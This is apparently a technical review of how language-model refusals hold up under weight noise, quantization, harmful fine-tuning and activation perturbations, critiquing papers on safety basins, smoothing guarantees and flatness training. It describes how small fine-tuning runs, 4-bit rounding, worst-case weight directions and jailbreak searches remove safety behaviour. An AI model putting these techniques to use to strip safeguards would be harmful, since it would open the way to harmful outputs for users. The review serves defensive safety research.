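The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original. In 7.6 billion dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have a length within a few thousandths of 260, so almost none of the perturbed weights are within 250 of the original weights. A model could comply with every harmful request at its original weights, and everywhere within 250 of them, and *p* could still be practically 1. Qwen2.5-7B is not such a model, but we know this because its original weights scored perfectly when tested directly on the same benchmark.

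To benefit from the theorem, a developer has to run the model with noise in its weights and draw that noise independently of the displacement. A company that hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it could add fresh noise after each round of fine-tuning. If the company publishes the weights, an attacker can leave the noise out. Publishing one noisy copy doesn't help, because that copy is a fixed set of weights at which an attacker can compute a gradient. Random draws agree closely enough that one is sufficient for ordinary operation, but this agreement doesn't protect that draw from someone who can inspect it.

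The score is also an average over requests. A model can have a *p* of 0.9 if it refuses nine requests in ten under all noise and always complies with the tenth. An attacker needs no displacement to make it comply with the tenth.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to prompts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first layer looks up a list of numbers for each one. Swapping one token for another has the same effect as changing the weights that hold those numbers, so the guarantee covers swaps between tokens whose lists are close enough. Few swaps qualify, and their examples mostly involve punctuation marks or tokens that differ only by a leading space. They present this extension as a heuristic and exclude attacks that change how the text splits into tokens.

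### Failures near noisy points

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality starts from the failures that noise does cause. Suppose a share μ of noisy points fail, with μ below one half. Then the median distance from a noisy point to the nearest failure satisfies

$$\text{median distance} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The right-hand side is positive because Φ⁻¹ is negative for shares below one half. The inequality resembles the fact that a ball has the least surface area for its volume. Under Gaussian noise, a failing region with share μ has the fewest noisy points close to it when it consists of everything on one side of a flat boundary.

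Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the inequality to image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and a classifier mislabels 1% of the copies made by adding noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a mislabeled image, although each copy is about 39 away from the original photograph. By the general form of the inequality, 99% of the copies lie within 0.47 of a mislabeled image.

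These errors move away very slowly as the error rate falls. At one error in a billion, the limit on the median distance is only 0.6. For a typical noisy copy to be 1 away from the nearest error, the classifier would have to fail on fewer than one copy in 10²³. In the five image models that Ford and colleagues tested, errors were already about as far from noisy images as the error rates allowed, so only a lower error rate in noise could move them further.

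The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere inside a sphere centered on the photograph and wrong everywhere outside it, and the sphere contains 99% of the noisy copies. The nearest error is then about 39 from the photograph but only about 0.16 from a typical noisy copy. A small pocket of errors could also lie closer to the clean photograph than any formula based on noise predicts.

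For a linear classifier, the same expression does give the exact distance from the clean image to the nearest error, and Ford and colleagues found that real image networks came close to this relationship. They estimated each distance by using gradients to search for errors. A network trained against attacks deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Individual images can also depart from the pattern. For one picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found a different one at 0.024.

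The two theorems are also consistent when applied to weights. Suppose that, under noise with σ = 0.003, exactly 10% of the noisy copies of a model comply with a certain harmful request. Smoothing guarantees that at least half the copies still refuse after the same displacement of up to 0.0038 is applied to all of them. The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the individual copies are within 0.0038 of weights that comply. Both can be true because the small displacement that makes a copy comply may differ from one copy to another.

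### Measures between the average and the maximum

Several measures give more weight to bad outcomes than an average does, without depending entirely on the worst one. A small example shows how these measures differ. An evaluator tries 1,000 equally likely perturbations on two models and scores the damage from each. For model A, 980 perturbations score 1, 19 score 10 and one scores 100. Model B's scores are the same except that its most damaging perturbation scores 10 instead of 100.

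| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Level that at most 5% of perturbations exceed | 1 | 1 |
| Level that at most 1% exceed | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 19 | 10 |
| Power mean, *q* = 10 | 50 | 6.8 |
| Power mean, *q* = 100 | 93 | 9.6 |
| Maximum | 100 | 10 |

A quantile is the level of damage that only a chosen share of perturbations exceed. Robey and colleagues propose a tolerance for yes-or-no failures, known as probabilistic robustness, and a quantile extends it to graded damage. A quantile is easy to interpret but doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so it can't distinguish model A from model B.

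A standard that requires a model to be right on most random perturbations does not measure whether an attacker can find the ones where it fails. Robey and colleagues trained a classifier to meet this standard on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For 88.55% of test images, it was right on at least 99 of 100 random perturbations. Under a gradient attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel, it was right on 0.71% of images, compared with 1.25% for an ordinary classifier. The random test was coarse, since an image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

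Their theory helps explain why this standard reduces accuracy so little. For a simple model of two classes of data, they prove that the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the dimension of the data, if the standard allows any fixed share of failures above zero, however small, but doesn't shrink if it allows none. The loss shrinks because, in high dimensions, nearly all of the worst-case damage falls within the allowed share of failures.

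The mean of the worst few percent, known in finance as conditional value at risk, does account for the size of the damage. It is never lower than the corresponding quantile and is easier to minimize, so Robey and colleagues used it for training. However, averaging dilutes the effect of very rare perturbations. If model A's most damaging perturbation came up once in a billion draws instead of once in a thousand, it would add only about 0.00001 to the mean of the worst 1%.

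*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such training methods across 229 image classifiers. The table gives its results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The column for random noise counts only images that the network labeled correctly without noise.

| Training | Correct, unaltered images | Still correct under random noise | Correct under the strongest attack |
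|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| On the mean of the worst random draws | 89.9% | 98.7% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

Training on adversarial examples also improved robustness to random noise, but training on random noise gave almost no robustness to attacks. The advantage grew when the noise was four times as large, with the network trained on adversarial examples staying correct 95% of the time and the one trained on random noise 70%. The network trained on the worst random draws classified 33% of images correctly under one gradient attack and none under another, so a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

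Power means form a continuous scale from the average to the maximum. For a damage score *L*,

$$M_q = \big(\mathbb{E}\,[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At *q* = 1, *M* is the average, and as *q* grows, the largest values dominate and *M* approaches the maximum. Rice, Bair and colleagues proposed *M* as a measure of robustness in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021). On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier had an average loss of 0.45 under random noise, lower than the 0.73 of a classifier trained against attacks. By *q* = 10, the ordinary classifier had the higher loss. Under attack, its loss was 18.1, compared with 1.4 for the classifier trained against attacks.

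Random sampling estimates power means badly when *q* is large, because it rarely draws the high-loss perturbations that largely determine the mean. Rice and colleagues therefore used gradients to guide the sampling toward high losses, strengthening the guidance step by step. With *q* = 1,000 and 500 steps for each method, random sampling estimated the ordinary classifier's power mean at 1.2, and guided sampling estimated it at 5.0. Both methods tend to miss the largest losses, so the higher estimate is better, but it was still far below the loss of 18.1 that an attack found.

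Robey and colleagues object that the value of *q* has no clear meaning for robustness, unlike a tolerance of 1%. Choosing *q* is even harder in high dimensions. For a linear score over 7.6 billion weights, a power mean with *q* = 1,000 is about 0.02% of the worst effect, and *q* must be about as large as the number of weights for the mean to reach half of the worst effect. For an activation vector with 4,096 entries, the power mean with *q* = 1,000 is 28% of the worst effect.

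If the outcome is only safe or unsafe, none of these measures adds information to the average. The quantile only shows whether the failure probability *A* exceeds the tolerance. If *A* is 1%, the mean of the worst 5% is *A* divided by 0.05, or 20%, and the power mean with *q* = 10 is the tenth root of *A*, or 63%. The 63% looks alarming but describes the same failures as the 1%. To learn more from these measures, an evaluator needs a graded score, such as the probability that the model complies or the severity of its reply.

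Some recent training methods favor the average case even when they use adversarial examples. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates such examples and gives the most damaging ones the least weight, which improves the probability of a correct label under random noise. In the exact formula, the weights completely cancel the attack's preference for damaging examples, so the method minimizes the average loss under ordinary noise. In practice, the method uses small batches of adversarial examples, so the weights only partly cancel that preference.

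For language models, the same measures usually describe variation in prompts or replies rather than numerical perturbations. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms, uses the mean risk over the worst 5% of its test prompts as its main safety comparison. This score depends on which prompts are in the test set and doesn't account for harmful prompts outside it.

Other work tries to measure rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. For a single prompt, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts a model's activations to create a less safe version, samples replies from that version, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This estimates the probability of a harmful reply with far fewer samples, provided the less safe version produces the same kinds of harmful replies as the original. *Quantifying Behavioral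 Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches over prompts instead, moving in stages toward those that cause more severe behavior while tracking their probability. It found rare, severe behavior in all twelve models it tested. The probabilities hold for a stated distribution of prompts, and an attacker who can try many prompts and keep the one that works isn't drawing from it.

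## Model weights: noise, fine-tuning and the worst direction

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open language models in random directions and measured how many harmful requests each altered model answered. Almost nothing changed close to the original weights, a region they called the safety basin, but refusals disappeared abruptly further out. In later measurements, moving the weights in the worst direction or along the paths that fine-tuning takes made refusals fail at distances far too short to matter in a random direction.

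### The safety basin and its score

Peng and colleagues drew each direction from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled it so that its length in each layer matched that of the layer's weights. A step of 0.1 therefore changes every layer by 10%. Without the rescaling, the same noise could barely affect a layer with large weights but ruin one with small weights, and plots of different models wouldn't be comparable. At each of 20 steps along a direction, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and searched its replies for typical refusal phrases.

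Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B all kept refusing harmful requests while their weights stayed within some distance of the original values. Beyond that distance, they stopped refusing almost immediately. They still wrote fluent text, so they were complying rather than breaking down.

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,[100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)], \qquad \text{over steps with } \text{ASR}(\alpha) < 100.$$

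ASR(α) is the attack success rate in percent after a step of size α, which they draw uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. They average the result over three random directions. Unlike Liu and colleagues' averaged-neighborhood score, this one doesn't subtract the undisturbed value, so being safe to begin with also raises a model's score.

The condition on the right excludes every step at which the model complies with all requests. A model that refuses everything up to a step of 0.1 and nothing beyond it would therefore score a perfect 100, and so would one that does the same up to 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the average depth of the basin and suggest measuring its width separately.

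They tested the score by fine-tuning two of the models on small sets of harmful examples.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning, 520 requests | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples, 80 requests | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| After 10 harmful examples, 520 requests | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 harmful examples, 520 requests | 90.2% | 94.0% |
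| After 100 harmful examples, 520 requests | 95.4% | 96.7% |

VISAGE ranked the two models correctly, but its scores did not indicate that fine-tuning on ten examples would ruin the safety of both. By choosing the model with the higher score, a customer would have gained about four percentage points.

Even the ordering is weak evidence. A score with no predictive value would order two models correctly half the time, and the plain attack success rate before fine-tuning gives the same order without random perturbations. The score is also noisy or sensitive to details of the setup. A second table in the same paper gives Vicuna-7B 77.37 instead of 73.26 with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), a difference equal to a third of the gap between the two models. For an older version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing the system prompt cut the score from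 74 to 21 without changing the original weights.

Peng and colleagues explain why a random test misses this kind of failure. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the fine-tuning path, so a plot on random axes would show hardly any movement along that path. They therefore plotted the path on an axis running from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Each of the five passes through the harmful examples moved Llama-2 further along this axis and eventually out of the safe region. When they added 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the safe region, and the final attack success rate was 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

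### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues plot benchmark scores as a model's weights move in three kinds of direction. They call the plot the most-case landscape for a random direction, the worst-case landscape for the worst direction, and the fine-tuning landscape for the straight line from the original weights to fine-tuned weights.

Chen and colleagues found basins in the most-case landscape for general knowledge, math and coding as well as for safety. Peng and colleagues had seen knowledge scores decline gradually, with no basin. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. A score based on probabilities changes with every small shift in the model, while a score based on whether the model refused changes only when a shift is large enough to alter the outcome. When Chen and colleagues used a probability-based score, the basin became a smooth curve.

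The flat floor of a safety basin doesn't show that the gradient is zero, because refusals may become less likely with every step while the count of refusals stays the same. Chen and colleagues reply that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because noisy copies of a model word their answers differently and still refuse. When asked for a plan to hack a government database, nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B all declined, in varied language. This is good evidence that refusals persist through real changes in the text, but it doesn't show how close any copy was to complying.

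Their statistical test put the share of harmless directions for Qwen2.5-7B above 90% at σ = 0.01 and at 65% at σ = 0.02. These noise levels seem inconsistent with their other results. Along one random direction, the safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001, but the coding score had fallen to zero by 0.006. Their description of the test also lists step sizes only up to 0.003. It seems safer to read the claim as applying to noise of a few thousandths.

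At any noise level, the test limits how common harmful directions can be, but not how harmful they are. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 trials. Even if all of them had been safe, the same statistical method could have ruled out only rates above about one harmful direction in 19,000. The directions an attacker would use are so much rarer than this that no feasible number of draws could show whether they exist.

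In the worst-case direction, performance collapses at the smallest step plotted for every model and every ability tested, and the curves coincide exactly. This is less informative than it looks, because the worst-case step is as long as the random noise. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect performance, whereas a search can put the whole step into directions that do.

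Their measurements of the distances between models show how large this budget is. All but one of the distances in the table are measured from the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Change to the weights | Length |
|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
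| Back to the base model, before instruction and safety training | 26 |
| To the official long-context version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to the separately trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

If the smallest step in the worst-case plot matches the smallest in the table of random results, 0.0005 per weight, its total length is more than 40. The base model is only 26 away from the fine-tuned model. The budget would then include the weights the model had before it was trained to refuse, so any model developed in a similar way would fail. To tell a robust model from a fragile one, an evaluator would have to shrink the budget until the search stopped succeeding, then compare the distances at which that happened.

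The same table shows that the length of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues report that safety collapses quickly along the direction of the harmful run, although that run moved the weights by only 0.071. The long-context version is more than 2,000 times as far away, yet moving toward it preserves safety about as well as random noise does. Alpaca lies between them, with a narrower safe region than random noise.

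They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, since most of these distances are below 251, and that staying inside preserves a model's abilities. The harmful run is also inside the basin by this measure. The figure of 251 comes from random noise, and at the distances of these runs it provides practically no guarantee about a step in a chosen direction.

Their fine-tuning plots are useful for comparing directions, but they can't show how much damage the actual fine-tuning run did. The plots scale each direction to the length of random noise, so the first step along the harmful direction is probably several hundred times as far from the original model as the fine-tuned model is.

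Bigger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and the 32-billion-weight version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models better withstand fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Their inference is based on the smoothing bound, in which doubling the tolerated noise doubles the guaranteed distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, that would raise the distance only from about 0.004 to about 0.008, and the short harmful fine-tuning run moved the weights 0.071.

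### Is harm perpendicular to alignment?

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a narrow safety basin whose width depends on the direction in which the weights move. The alignment direction is the aligned model's weights minus those of the base model it was built on. Moving along this direction mostly preserved refusals, while moving along directions obtained by fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly destroyed them. The longest tolerated step in the alignment direction was 13 times as long as in the harmful direction for Llama-2, 44 times for Qwen-2 and 67 times for Gemma-2.

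These ratios are good evidence that the safe region has very different widths in different directions. Yang and colleagues also argue that the danger lies in the directions perpendicular to the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and computed the cosine of the angle between each resulting change in the weights and the alignment direction. A cosine of 0 means the two are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.0085 for random directions. They take the lower number as a sign that harmful updates lie mainly in the perpendicular space.

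Both numbers are close to zero, though, as they would be for nearly any direction in a space with billions of dimensions. If being perpendicular to the alignment direction were enough to cause damage, random noise would cause it too. Harmful updates must have some property that random ones lack and that the angle doesn't measure.

The reported cosine for random directions, 0.0085, is also puzzling. For two random directions among 7 billion weights, the cosine would typically have a magnitude of about 0.00001, nearly a thousand times smaller. The calculation may have compared smaller blocks of weights one at a time. Until that is clear, the difference between 0.0006 and 0.0085 is only weak support for the argument.

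Moving along the alignment direction is also not always safe, because a long enough step backward leads to the base model, which never learned to refuse. The tolerance measure takes the longest safe step in either direction, so a high value could come from forward steps alone.

AsFT is also the name of a training method based on this picture. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_{\perp}\,\Delta W\|^2,$$

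where Δ*W* is the change in the weights, *C*<sub>⊥</sub> keeps only the part perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength. The method works well in their tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly news articles to classify, of which 10% were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model giving unsafe answers to 17.6% of new malicious instructions, and AsFT reduced this to 4.0% with the same accuracy on the news task. Averaged over four models, the unsafe share fell from 43.1% to 7.6%.

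Yang and colleagues' defense may work because it keeps the model close to where it started, rather than for the reason they intended. If the alignment direction is a single direction, nearly the whole update is perpendicular to it, so penalizing the perpendicular part is almost the same as penalizing the whole update. They also tried penalizing only the part along the alignment direction, which didn't help, as one would expect if that part is almost zero anyway. Testing a penalty on the total length of the update would separate the two explanations. Their comparisons include Lisa, which limits drift as part of a more elaborate scheme, but no plain penalty on length.

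Springer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from perpendicular directions. In their account, an update perpendicular to the few directions that matter for safety is harmless at first, and the trouble is that it doesn't stay perpendicular. Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and *t* the training time. For small *t*, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g .$$

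The first term moves the weights in a straight line against the gradient *g*. The second term describes how the path bends as the gradient changes along the way, which depends on ∇*g*, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Even if *g* has no component in a sensitive direction, the second term may have one.

Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights, *x* and *y*, both starting at zero, and that safety depends only on *y*. Let the fine-tuning loss be −*x* − *cxy*. At the start the gradient points only along *x*, so fine-tuning looks safe. But as *x* grows, increasing *y* also lowers the loss. After time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *ct*²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λ*y*², it is about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

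Springer and colleagues prove that this fourth-power growth is a lower bound early in training under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the fine-tuning gradient must start out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path toward them. The argument depends most on the last condition, which corresponds to *c* in the example, but they didn't measure it in a real model because doing so requires too much computation. The theorem may therefore explain sudden failures, but we don't know how often real fine-tuning meets its conditions.

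They measured an overlap score, which multiplies a fine-tuned model's weight changes by the curvature matrix for safe replies. It estimates the damage in the direction fine-tuning took, rather than in a random or worst-case direction. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced overlaps similar to those of openly harmful data, and most harmless datasets produced much lower ones. The score failed to flag 100 Alpaca examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It also gave no clear signal for LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights.

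### Rounding and noise can already do harm

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary disturbances are a concern for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, although the basin experiments suggest they are not. The table gives three measures of attack success. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a rise indicates general damage.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
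|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weight noise, low | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, medium | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, high | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled attack success, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, while barely affecting perplexity. A low level of Gaussian noise harmed general performance more than this rounding did, but weakened refusals less. Medium noise raised perplexity as much as rounding both weights and activations, but the rounding led to far more compliance with harmful requests. A model's score under Gaussian noise would have been a poor guide to its behavior after rounding.

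Rounding also requires no averaging, because each model has exactly one rounded version once the developer has picked a rounding method. The developer can test that version directly.

The choice of measure matters more as the damage grows. The last column counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so a model that produces nonsense looks unsafe. The HarmBench classifier checks for harmful content. The two measures differ by almost 12 percentage points under high noise, compared with less than 3 for the unaltered model, and some of the extra "successes" are probably garbled text. Phrase matching can also mistake other replies for refusals. Peng and colleagues noticed that a base model appeared to refuse some requests because it was repeating its system prompt, which contained refusal phrases.

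Part of the disagreement with the basin experiments must come from the requests. The unperturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 0.4% of the AdvBench requests that Peng and colleagues used and about 10% of the HarmBench requests. If a model only narrowly refuses some requests, a small perturbation is enough to make it comply with them. A basin measured on requests that the model easily refuses looks flat because all of them are far from the boundary between refusal and compliance. The amounts of noise are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues give scales from 1 to 2, which are far too large to be standard deviations per weight.

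Weight noise can also make a model look safer. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 on six published jailbreak prompts that had been effective against it. Four worked on the original weights, and slightly altered versions of the model resisted more of them. Searches against the original model had produced the prompts, so small changes to the weights could make them fail. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for prompts that work on the original and several noisy copies at once. The improvement against existing attacks is therefore little evidence of resistance to new ones.

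### Training for flatness

If disturbing the weights weakens refusals, developers can try to train models whose loss stays low when the weights change, either on average or in the worst direction.

For average flatness, Chen and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to the weights before each calculation, compute the gradient at the noisy weights, and apply the resulting update to the original ones. Over many steps this minimizes the average loss in the neighborhood. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, aims at the worst direction instead:

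$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\; L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

In practice, sharpness-aware minimization takes one step of length ρ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses that to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradient calculations instead of one. Wen, Ma and Li showed that this single step isn't equivalent to a full search for the worst direction.

Using a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, Chen and colleagues compared the two with each other and with continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random noise during training. They then added noise to the trained models or fine-tuned them on computer code, and measured how well the models still predicted the web text from their original training. The models' losses started between 3.05 and 3.23. The lengths below are calculated from the paper's per-weight figures.

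| Training method | Loss after noise of length 394 | After fine-tuning by 1.7 | After fine-tuning by 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 7.41 | 6.24 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 6.62 | 6.08 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 5.01 | 3.38 | 5.55 |
| Light dropout | 4.97 | 8.71 | 11.72 |
| Heavy dropout | 3.72 | 5.08 | 7.87 |
| Gaussian noise in the weights | 3.52 | 3.45 | 5.18 |

Noise training gave the lowest loss under noise and after the longest fine-tuning. SAM with the larger radius did slightly better after shorter fine-tuning. The same crossover appeared with fine-tuning on math or on general web text. A plausible reason is that SAM prepares a model for the worst step of length 1, so its advantage fades once fine-tuning moves the weights well beyond that distance.

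The model with light dropout withstood noise much better than the ordinary model but forgot far more during fine-tuning. This contradicts the strict correspondence that Chen and colleagues see between resilience to noise and resilience to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did more damage than noise of equal length. Noise of length 56 raised the ordinary model's loss only from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning that moved its weights by 3.9 raised the loss to 8.07. Chen and colleagues had described the damage from noise as an upper bound on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, reasoning that training meant to improve a model should hurt it less than blind noise. The two sets of curves look alike because the fine-tuning distances are on a scale 100 times smaller.

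These results all concern forgetting in a small model that never had safety training. The evidence on refusals in larger models comes from two papers published in 2026.

Liu and colleagues use zeroth-order optimization, which needs only values of the loss and no gradients. It adds a random perturbation *v* to the weights, then subtracts the same perturbation, and compares the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\;v .$$

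Averaged over many draws, this estimate equals the gradient of the noise-averaged loss, so a step against it makes the neighborhood safer on average. They take these steps after ordinary safety training, reasoning that where the ordinary gradient is zero, a small step hardly changes the loss at the center but can still lower the average around it.

Zeroth-order refinement produces modest gains. With weights and activations both rounded to 4 bits, the original model's attack success rate was 25.7%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. A hundred more steps of ordinary safety training reduced it to 14.7%, and zeroth-order refinement of the most sensitive layers reduced it to 12.3%. In a separate comparison, ten zeroth-order steps helped more than ten further ordinary steps. However, when the refinement covered all layers, none of the three measures improved under high weight noise, which is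 the disturbance the method trains against. One likely reason is that each gradient estimate uses a single random direction, and with 8 billion weights, that direction captures about 1/90,000 of the gradient's length.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AsFT, introduce ShaPO in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. ShaPO trains against the worst direction within a small part of the model. It first fits a simple classifier to the final layer's activations to separate safe from unsafe replies, then selects the 1% of neurons whose outputs align most closely with what the classifier detects. It applies SAM's perturbation only to those neurons. In the paper's measurements, perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in loss, while random sets of the same size accounted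 for much less.

To check whether the choice of neurons matters, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, a standard objective that teaches a model to prefer the better of two replies. They then used two automated judges to compare four versions on benchmarks unlike the training data. The version without flatness training gave unsafe replies to 28.8% and 16.9% of requests, according to the two judges. The rates were almost the same with SAM on randomly chosen neurons, at 28.6% and 16.9%. They fell to 26.8% and 15.1% with SAM on all neurons, and to 26.3% and 14.1% with SAM on the selected ones. This ordering fits the idea that harm depends on a few directions that a random choice misses, but the differences are small. On requests like those in the training data, the selected neurons gave no consistent advantage.

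ShaPO's headline results are much better. On requests like those in the training data, one judge rated 2.8% of its replies unsafe, against 26.6% for DPO. Most of that difference isn't due to flatness, since Dr.DPO, an objective designed to tolerate mislabeled training pairs, reaches 4.4% without it.

These benchmarks test new requests without changing the weights, so the evidence about disturbed weights comes from measuring curvature. The largest curvature eigenvalue was 25.2 for the base model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. Near a minimum, the length of the shortest damaging step is proportional to one over the square root of that eigenvalue. If nothing else differs, the drop from 9.5 to 6.2 makes this step about 23% longer. Accidental noise would then have to be somewhat stronger to do the same damage, and someone fine-tuning the model to cause that damage deliberately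 would need to train only slightly longer.

Flatness before fine-tuning may not last. *When Safety Routing Breaks* examines models in which safety training had reduced the largest curvature eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 in most layers. By that measure, the models were very flat, even in the worst direction. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In one part of the final layer, the largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

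Some of the initial flatness may only reflect the model's confidence in refusing. The curvature estimate uses gradients of the log probability of a refusal, which shrink toward zero as the model becomes certain to refuse. A confident model would therefore look flat even if its weights were no further from those at which it complies. LoRA and a variant of SAM both slowed the collapse when the fine-tuning set was small, but protected less as the set grew.

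## Activations: random directions against meaningful ones

An activation vector has far fewer dimensions than a model's weights, so random directions in activation space should lie closer to harmful ones than random directions in weight space do. The evidence seems to conflict. Interpretability researchers have found that models tolerate surprisingly large random changes to their activations, and safety researchers that such changes can make a model comply with harmful requests.

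### Activation plateaus

Most of these experiments change the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took these vectors from an early layer of the small language model GPT-2, rotated them in random directions without changing their length, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. When the starting vector came from real text, the predictions barely changed until it had rotated by about 40 degrees. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau, and it did not appear when the starting vector was itself random.

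A 40-degree rotation moves a vector by 68% of its own length, so the plateau is wide in random directions. Predictions began to change at a smaller angle when the vector was rotated toward another real activation, so the plateau was narrower in those directions.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, shifted a model's activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. Between unrelated prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, switched abruptly around the middle, and stayed nearly constant again. Between prompts with almost the same meaning, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed gradually. Untrained models had no such plateaus, and the switch became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other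 model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2.

### The choice of random direction

The random directions an evaluator uses for comparison affect how special a real direction looks. The simplest choice is isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so many researchers draw random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real ones.

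Heimersheim and Mendel did match their random vectors in this way, but Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found another flaw. The direction from an activation *x* toward a target *y* is *y* − *x*, so following it also removes part of *x*, which has a large effect of its own. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and matched random directions had almost the same effect. Although the plateaus don't depend on that comparison, Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result about real directions.

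Matched random directions still had more effect than isotropic ones. To see why, suppose real activations vary mostly within 100 of 4,096 dimensions and one harmful direction lies among those 100. Matched noise then typically has 10% of its length along the harmful direction, and isotropic noise only 1.6%. An evaluator could make a model look several times more robust just by switching to isotropic noise. Isotropic noise reasonably approximates small numerical errors, but matched noise better represents changes in the model's input.

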